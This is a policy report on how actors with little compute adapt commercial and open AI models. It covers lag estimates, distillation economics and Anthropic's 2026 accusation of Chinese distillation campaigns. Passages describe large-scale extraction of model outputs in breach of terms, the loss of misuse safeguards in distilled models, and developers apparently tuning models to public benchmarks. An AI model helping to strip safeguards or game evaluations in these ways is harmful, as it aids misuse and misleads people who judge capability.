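# How far states and groups behind the AI frontier get by adapting commercial and open models

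## What it means to adapt commercial AI, and how being behind is measured

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", and most states, firms and armed or criminal groups cannot pay for it. They can still use and modify these models. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, others sell access over the internet, and chips that run AI are on general sale. Governments that restrict chip exports and companies that decide whether to publish a model are therefore both unsure how much dangerous capability others gain by adapting a model they could never have built, and how long after the leaders they gain it.

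Suppose a group has a tenth of the compute of a leading laboratory and wants a capability that the laboratory's newest model already has. What can the group get, and when? Gaps this large exist. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The gap is far wider for a militia or a criminal gang.

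### Models, followers and three routes

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in 2023, but it stopped being one long ago. A *follower* is a state, company or group that cannot build a frontier model and adapts models that others have built.

Followers can use two kinds of model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights (the numbers that training sets, also called parameters) of an *open-weight model*. A *closed model* is available only through a service that its developer controls. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer selling access can charge for it and add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both abilities and cannot take the release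 back.

There are three main ways to adapt existing AI. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, a museum might train an open-weight model on its own catalogue until the model drafts exhibit labels in the house style. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A publisher might have a large model write out solutions to fifty thousand school arithmetic problems, then use them to train a small model that can run on a phone. *Integration* is building an existing model or chip into a larger system. A fruit packer might connect a ready-made image-recognition model to a conveyor belt that pushes bruised apples aside.

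Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a developer willing to sell fine-tuning as a service, as some do. Distillation requires a large supply of answers from the stronger model and enough compute to train on them. Integration may involve no model training, but it requires engineering, testing and people who learn to work with the result. One project may well use all three. Pilz and colleagues also discuss theft of the weights, which is not itself adaptation but leaves the thief in roughly the same position as someone who has just downloaded a model's weights.

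### Lag and uplift

Two measures describe how far behind a follower is and how much that matters. *Lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of performance and a follower's model reaching it. If a frontier model first passes a test in January and an open-weight model first passes it in September, the lag on that test is eight months. *Uplift* is how much better a person or group does at a task with AI than with the best alternative, such as a search engine. Measuring it means comparing people who have a model with similar people who do not.

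A small lag behind the frontier does not imply a large uplift. In a hypothetical example, trainee mechanics correctly diagnose 60 engine faults in 100 with a search engine and the workshop manuals, and 64 with the best frontier model. If an open-weight model matches the frontier model a month later, its lag is only one month, but it still adds only four correct diagnoses per 100 faults. The other 36 faults may require a practised ear or a tool the trainees do not own.

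A group that lags far behind the frontier can still get a large uplift. Pilz and colleagues point out that models often become useful once they pass a threshold. Language models trained with little compute struggle to produce a coherent sentence, but with more compute they become good enough to run a chatbot. Someone who needs only a passable chatbot therefore loses little by being two years behind. The same lag may remove nearly all of a model's value in competitive fields such as algorithmic trading, where the value comes from beating an opponent and a slight edge can decide the outcome. A two-year-old model could therefore be good enough to use against an undefended target but nearly useless against a defender with a current model.

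Lag is also a weak measure because it depends on the test. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. A follower's model may therefore match a frontier model's benchmark scores while remaining well behind it on practical work.

### The case for rapid spread: training gets cheaper

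In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute falls of this kind to two trends. Chips do more work per dollar, with the price performance of AI chips doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same result. In slightly simplified notation, their model is

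p = A(H(i))

where i is the money that a developer invests in training compute, H converts dollars into computing operations, A converts operations into performance, and p is the performance of the finished model. Over time H yields more operations for each dollar, and A more performance for each operation.

The investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance p falls every year, so more and more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The performance that a fixed investment i can achieve also rises every year. This *performance effect* benefits everyone, including the developers who already spend the most. The same improvements that let followers reach an old capability therefore tend to give the leaders new ones.

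Suppose a laboratory trains a model with C operations, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given performance to a third every year. After t years, the same performance takes C/3ᵗ operations. A follower with a tenth of the compute can match the model's performance when 3ᵗ = 10, which gives t = ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

The case of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, comes close to this figure. Pilz and colleagues put its training cost at $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Cheaper chips may have contributed to that saving, as well as better algorithms. In the illustration, a follower that held its budget constant rather than its compute would also gain from cheaper chips. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the follower's wait would shrink to about 1.6 years.

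Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, or about 29-fold over 2.1 years. If the leader keeps that pace, a follower that began with a tenth of its compute and never bought more would have about one 290th after 2.1 years. With efficiency still improving threefold a year, the follower would then need a little over five years to match what the leader had reached by that point. The lag can therefore grow even when efficiency improves at a constant rate, if only the leader keeps buying compute.

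All these figures depend on the assumed rate of improvement, which is very uncertain. The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a more recent essay that also counts the later stages of training, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Aaron Scher measured catching up directly in a 2025 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median line implied a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, and a weighted average implied nearly 60-fold. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with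 an 80% range from 2 to 200.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Wait for a follower with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |
| 20-fold | 9 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months |

Scher expects catching up to go faster than progress at the frontier because followers can train on text that a leading model generates, and they know from the leader's success that the result is possible. But his lines are noisy, implying yearly falls of anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold for individual scores. A commenter on the full version of the study took this spread as evidence that the method was unreliable. The commenter still agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

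Small followers may also get much less than the full rate, because most efficiency gains seem to increase with the compute used in training. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as compute grows. The largest was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. However, the experiments were small, and the estimate depends on extending the trend across about five more orders of magnitude.

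The discussion so far has assumed that the follower trains its own model from scratch. Pilz and colleagues start from the same assumption, and also assume that spending stays constant and that every actor has equal access to improvements. They then relax all three assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and have become secretive, and both changes make followers wait longer. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

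Adaptation shortens the lag behind the frontier, in some cases to nothing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a follower with the hardware to run the model has its capabilities that same day, however little compute it has for training. A follower can use a closed model even sooner, but only for as long as the developer permits and without whatever the safeguards withhold. Epoch AI guesses in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it, and that the compute savings are much larger for a follower that wants one narrow skill. That is worrying because a group with a harmful purpose may want only one. A group with a tenth of the leader's compute might therefore wait two years for a capability or not wait at all, depending largely on what others choose to release.

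In *The Great AI Game*, a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that countries other than the United States and China can obtain "strategically sufficient" AI without building frontier models, because open models have repeatedly closed most of the gap with the frontier within months. He does not treat this pattern as permanent, because he expects leading firms to protect their models more aggressively.

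Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest spenders and to spread afterwards. This gives defenders a *preparation window*, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. But some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about a thousandth as many operations to train as GPT-3. Latecomers can also catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so additional compute barely improves it.

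### The case for slow absorption: using technology is hard

Cheap access to a technology does not guarantee the ability to use it, and military history has many examples. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which applies to AI a theory he developed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010).

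Horowitz's theory of *adoption capacity* is that a state or group needs two things to take up a new way of fighting: enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The British navy had the money for aircraft carriers and invented them in 1918. But it was deeply committed to the battleship, and at first used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union then tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

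Expensive innovations favour wealthy states, but innovations that disrupt the organisations adopting them can favour smaller and nimbler actors. Horowitz includes suicide terrorism by non-state groups among his cases. A follower with little bureaucracy may adopt a disruptive tool faster than a large army would.

Horowitz set out two scenarios for how military AI might spread. If military uses stay close to commercial ones, they should spread quickly and being first should give little lasting advantage, because a trained model is software, which is expensive to create but far cheaper to run. They should spread slowly if the most important uses have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates an entire battle, or if armies must harden commercial models against hacking and deception. Today's general-purpose language models arrived after he wrote, and they make the first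 scenario look more plausible than it did then. He also expected militaries to face heavy organisational demands in either scenario, and that prediction has held up better because it does not depend on the type of model.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that imitating advanced weapons has become harder over time. They say the complexity of weapons has grown exponentially since the second industrial revolution, enough to cancel the help that latecomers get from globalisation and better communications. This contradicts the usual view in international relations that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what others paid to invent. The Gillis compare Germany's naval challenge to Britain before the First World War with China's effort to imitate American stealth fighters.

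*Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, an interview by Gady (2019), explains the mechanism most clearly. Much of the knowledge behind a modern weapon is tacit, meaning that many individuals hold it through experience and no blueprint records it. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter, can also be catastrophic. According to Mauro Gilli, China had worked on one class of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in a decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

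The Gillis' argument seems weakest for the AI model itself. Someone who steals a drawing of a jet engine still has to build the engine, but a downloaded model is complete and works exactly as the original does, so the follower can use it without whatever tacit skill went into training it. Imitation in AI can be quick even without the weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. The argument is stronger for integration, where the follower must make the model work with sensors, radios, airframes and crews that nobody designed to go together.

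Their own forecast about drones shows the risk of applying the argument too broadly. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded, partly because reliable drones were hard to develop and most countries lacked the communications to operate them. By July 2026, Späth was reporting that more than 200 companies in Ukraine were involved in making AI-powered drones. Reasoning that fits a stealth fighter, which has hundreds of thousands of components, may not apply to a cheap drone that its makers expect to be lost.

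In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most economically from a general-purpose technology, one with uses across most of the economy, is the one that spreads it most widely, even if another country invented it. Germany had the leading chemists of the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and basic chemical processes through many industries. Ding credits "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. *Engines of power* applies similar reasoning to armed forces, arguing that general-purpose technologies transform militaries broadly but late, and that the advantage goes to those with a strong industrial base in the technology.

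Critics have questioned how much Ding's theory can predict. In a review roundtable, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in retrospect, because nobody can say in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions separate good skill infrastructure from bad. Ding concedes that he has not specified them, and answers Drezner by citing attempts to identify general-purpose technologies early from patent data. Scale is a more serious limit for followers, because the theory explains national productivity over decades, while a criminal group needs one tool that works, perhaps for a few weeks.

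### What evidence would favour each

Both expectations could hold at once for different tasks, so the useful evidence is specific to a task. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons that vary either the model or the user's skill and hold the other constant. Researchers can give people of equal skill different models, or no model, and compare their results. If novices with a recent open-weight model do far better than novices with a search engine, then lack of access to models was holding them back, and cheaper training will remove that obstacle. Researchers can also give the same model to people of differing skill. If experts gain a great deal and novices almost nothing, then novices are held back by their limited capacity to absorb the technology.

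If AI capabilities spread rapidly in practice, poorly funded groups would, within months of an open release, do things that only leading states or companies could do before. Lags would also stay short on new tests that no developer had trained for. If absorption were slow, followers' models would match the frontier on benchmarks while their users' results barely improved, or organisations would take years to get from a working demonstration to routine use.

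A single incident will seldom show whether AI capability is spreading rapidly. If a well-staffed intelligence service succeeds with a commercial model, its success doesn't show whether the model would have been enough without the organisation. The same operation by a handful of people with no relevant training would be much stronger evidence for rapid spread. A lack of reported incidents is also hard to interpret, because groups rarely publicise their failures with AI and have good reason to hide their successes.

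## How far open models trail the best closed ones

As of early December 2026, the strongest model anyone can download is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On one widely used scale, it has matched a level that a closed model first reached three months earlier. Estimates of the lag for other open-weight models released in 2026 range from about three to eight months. Much of that range comes from differences in which tests people use and how they count the months.

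### How the main estimates work

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to measure a lag, because the best models get nearly everything right within a few years, or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine benchmarks. If models X and Y took one test, and Y and Z took a harder one, then Y's results link the two tests, and a statistical fit can place all three models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such scale.

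Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they took the best open-weight model then available and identified the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the reruns. This rule is generous to open models. If they had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

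The choice of rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). On scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it could count as level with a more recent model.

The average gap over the period was 8 index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon", the research group METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. If that still holds, the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

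The US government has its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its estimate is longer. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations, where examiners must work out both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. Model i solves task j with probability

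pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's capability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Since 400 points means ten times the odds of success, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks of a difficulty at which DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half.

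CAISI then tested GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The newest comparison, from 3 December, is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). It uses the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis also calculates by the examination method. For each open model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching its score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on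 1 December.

The figures of 64 and 93 days describe the same model. An open model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open model replaces it. Epoch AI's average includes those days, while Raschka's figures measure each model's lag on its release day, when it is smallest. His matching rule is equivalent to Epoch AI's stricter one, so his figures are best compared with Epoch AI's figure of six months, although the two cover different periods.

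### Why the estimates disagree

Two estimates of GLM-5.2's lag can be compared directly because both count from the same release date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index, and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, which is 3.4 months older. CAISI put the lag at six months, nearly twice as long, because it chose different tests and ran them differently.

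The difference was larger still for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI judged the model about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own technical paper as acknowledging a lag of three to six months. CAISI committed to its own list of tests in advance and included two that are not public.

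| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |

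GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scored 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro. PortBench may separate strong models from weaker ones better than tests that most models have nearly mastered, so the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's two scores doesn't by itself show that DeepSeek tuned the model to the well-known tests. Whatever the cause, someone who chose DeepSeek V4 Pro for its public scores would expect too much of it.

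Other evidence also suggests tuning. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay by the people who run the benchmark WeirdML, estimates that the gap is almost twice as long as public benchmarks indicate. If the same correction applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its 93-day gap would become nearly six months. Raschka put its predecessor, Kimi K3, 95 days behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six, partly because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, praised its scores but noticed a brittleness that he also suspected came from tuning.

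Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is by setting it up badly. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2's scores on math tests were 5–10% lower without it. People with private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, and the WeirdML essay warns that bugs at those companies can slightly degrade a model and make the gap look larger. CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights, running them on servers it rented and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's scores.

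Effort settings have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz points out that all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its maximum setting, at which it typically wrote far more text than its rivals on similar tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro is wordy too, generating 150 million tokens (word fragments) on the Intelligence Index against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. CAISI caps the tokens a model may use on its agent tests, which probably lowers the scores of wordy models like this one.

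### Models that laboratories hold back

All of these estimates measure the time between release dates, not between the dates when models finished training. The choice of release date matters a little for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot sold access from 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights. For closed models, the delay between training and release can be much longer, and outsiders usually cannot see it. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score.

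Claude Mythos Preview gives partial evidence of how far restricted models are ahead of public ones. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in April 2026, then put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale in June. Raschka counts Amazon Ergo's 175-day lag from Fable 5, and counting from Mythos Preview would add about two months. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 78%, so the restricted model was not far ahead of the public frontier on general software work. On CAISI's two hacking tests, it clearly beat GPT-5.5 on one and scored slightly lower on the other.

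Companies withhold some models entirely and release others without their weights. Meta used to publish the weights of its leading models, but it offers Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, above every open-weight model of the time and about level with the models Anthropic and OpenAI had released in February. If Meta had published the weights, open models would have been roughly two months behind the best closed ones that April. The lag therefore depends on what a handful of companies decide to publish, and it could change quickly if they changed their minds.

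### What it takes to run one

The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro each have 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for serving models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 data-centre chips, and several machines with these chips for heavy use.

Renting is much cheaper than buying. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour at its "spot" rate, a discounted price for capacity that the provider can take back. Running it around the clock would cost about $46,000 a month, roughly a hundredth of what it cost to train GPT-3 in 2020. A state agency or a successful criminal group could afford that, although it would also need engineers to keep the system working.

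The lag is longer for someone with a single gaming graphics card. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,561 gigabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of the best such card. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It cautioned that the real lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to benchmarks. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model of GLM-5.2's class will fit on one card in roughly 18 months. If that forecast and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 are both right, the card's owner would by then be about two years behind the frontier.

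### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

The gap between the best open and closed models has widened slightly on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months and 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025. The figures for early 2026 are four months and 8 points. The 90% confidence interval on the 8-point figure runs from 7 to 11, so the change may be noise.

CAISI's reports suggest that the gap with the best closed models narrowed from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but CAISI changed its tests between the two reports. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done particularly badly. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 42% compared with 44%.

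Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest gap of these, at 64 days, but Ergo followed less than a month later with a gap of 175 days.

The gap has changed most on the Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported in October that the model had scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. No open-weight model had come so close to the top. By early December, it scored 46 or 47, about 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened because Artificial Analysis had moved to a new version of the index with several harder tests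 and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

Because the frontier is moving faster, open models can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in capability. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which implies about 2.2 points a month since April. Epoch AI changed its scoring method between the two reports, but Bogaart et al. say this moved most scores by only about a point. At the newer pace, a four-month lag means a gap of about twice as many points as before.

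Followers are nevertheless getting more practical use out of open models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Open models may have become useful enough for this work without getting any closer to the frontier.

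Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu AI, thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening", according to a remark Epoch AI quoted in an April essay. He was comparing countries rather than open and closed models, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. His view deserves some weight because, if he is right, his own company is among those falling behind. Epoch AI gives reasons to expect a wider gap: American companies are building data centres on an enormous scale while export controls limit Chinese ones, and the leaders can use their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI also found that the lag had been roughly constant until then, and guessed that this was because the gap in total compute had not changed much. Distillation may also have helped keep the lag short.

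Tang's view may soon be tested. In late November EconoTimes reported that American limits on access to advanced computing could delay Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag will grow by a day each day until Zhipu, Moonshot or another developer releases a better open model.

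## Distillation by Chinese AI companies

Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that have far less compute than their American rivals, yet these models trail the frontier by only a few months. American officials say the Chinese companies do this through distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, an unnamed US official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

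American companies could lengthen the lag, and give defenders more time to prepare, by guarding their models better, but only to the extent that distillation explains why the lag is short.

### What a student learns from a teacher

Distillation, in the original technical sense that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, trains a *student* model to match the probabilities that a *teacher* model assigns to each possible next word. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to closed models do not reveal enough for this. Outsiders can collect only the teacher's text, so they train the student to predict that text instead.

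A language model learns in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it imitates good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and a checker rewards the attempts that succeed. A teacher model can contribute at every stage, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The teacher's outputs can serve as extra text or as reasoning to imitate, and the teacher can also filter out bad data or grade the student's attempts.

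The student must still make the attempts itself. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek did this for the reasoning model that made it famous. The model attempted each problem 16 times, and simple rules scored each attempt, mostly on whether the final answer was right. Attempt i then received the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and attempts with a negative weight less likely. The model therefore learns which of its own habits lead to right answers, and another model's solutions cannot tell it that.

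If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning and all of them fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. A student model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16, compared with 56% for one that solves it once in 20. Worked examples from a teacher model can raise the student's success rate from the lower level to the higher one, and the student can then improve by itself. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) calls such examples "cold-start data" and argues that the real leaps in capability come afterwards, from reinforcement learning.

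DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems without worked examples. It trained R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of worked examples. This version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (72% on one test, against 47%) but scored only 59% on AIME. A round of reinforcement learning then raised its AIME score to 74%. In this case, the examples seem to have mainly taught the model to write readable answers and follow instructions, while much of its problem-solving skill came from reinforcement learning.

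Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because its web data contained many answers those models had written. They say they did not add such text on purpose.

### How much a smaller student keeps

DeepSeek also used R1 as a teacher for smaller models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

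| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The count of active parameters understates the teacher's size. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, 21 times as many as the 32-billion student, so that student kept a lot of R1's capability for its size. The smallest student kept much less, scoring 33.8% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. It still scored 83.9% on MATH, a set of mostly easier problems, so someone who tested it only on MATH would badly overestimate its capability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad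 set of capabilities.

According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), DeepSeek's small models performed better after distillation than they would have after the same reinforcement learning. This is useful to a follower that lacks the resources for large-scale reinforcement learning. Such a follower can also use R1 as the teacher instead of a closed model, because R1's weights are public. CNAS similarly says that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a capability and published its model, other Chinese developers can distil from that model.

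In 2023, distillation looked like a poor way to match a leading model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, much of it ChatGPT conversations posted online. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the models trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up its confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. Narrow imitation worked much better, and a model trained on about 6,000 examples in the style of a single test of factual questions came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test.

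The finding about style is now mostly out of date. Epoch AI says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, more than 25 times the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used, and student models now imitate long chains of reasoning as well as chat answers. Two of the 2023 conclusions still hold. Narrow skills are much easier to copy than broad ability, and the strength of the student's base model limits what it can learn.

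### The accusations of 2026 and China's reply

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning when R1 came out in early 2025. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and on "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task using tools. DeepSeek focused more on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

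Anthropic concluded that the rapid advances of Chinese companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models, but it published no measurement of this. It also competes with these companies and favours export controls on chips, which it says distillation campaigns undermine. Its warning that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections against misuse is easier to accept, because training a model on answers to coding problems does not teach it what the original would refuse.

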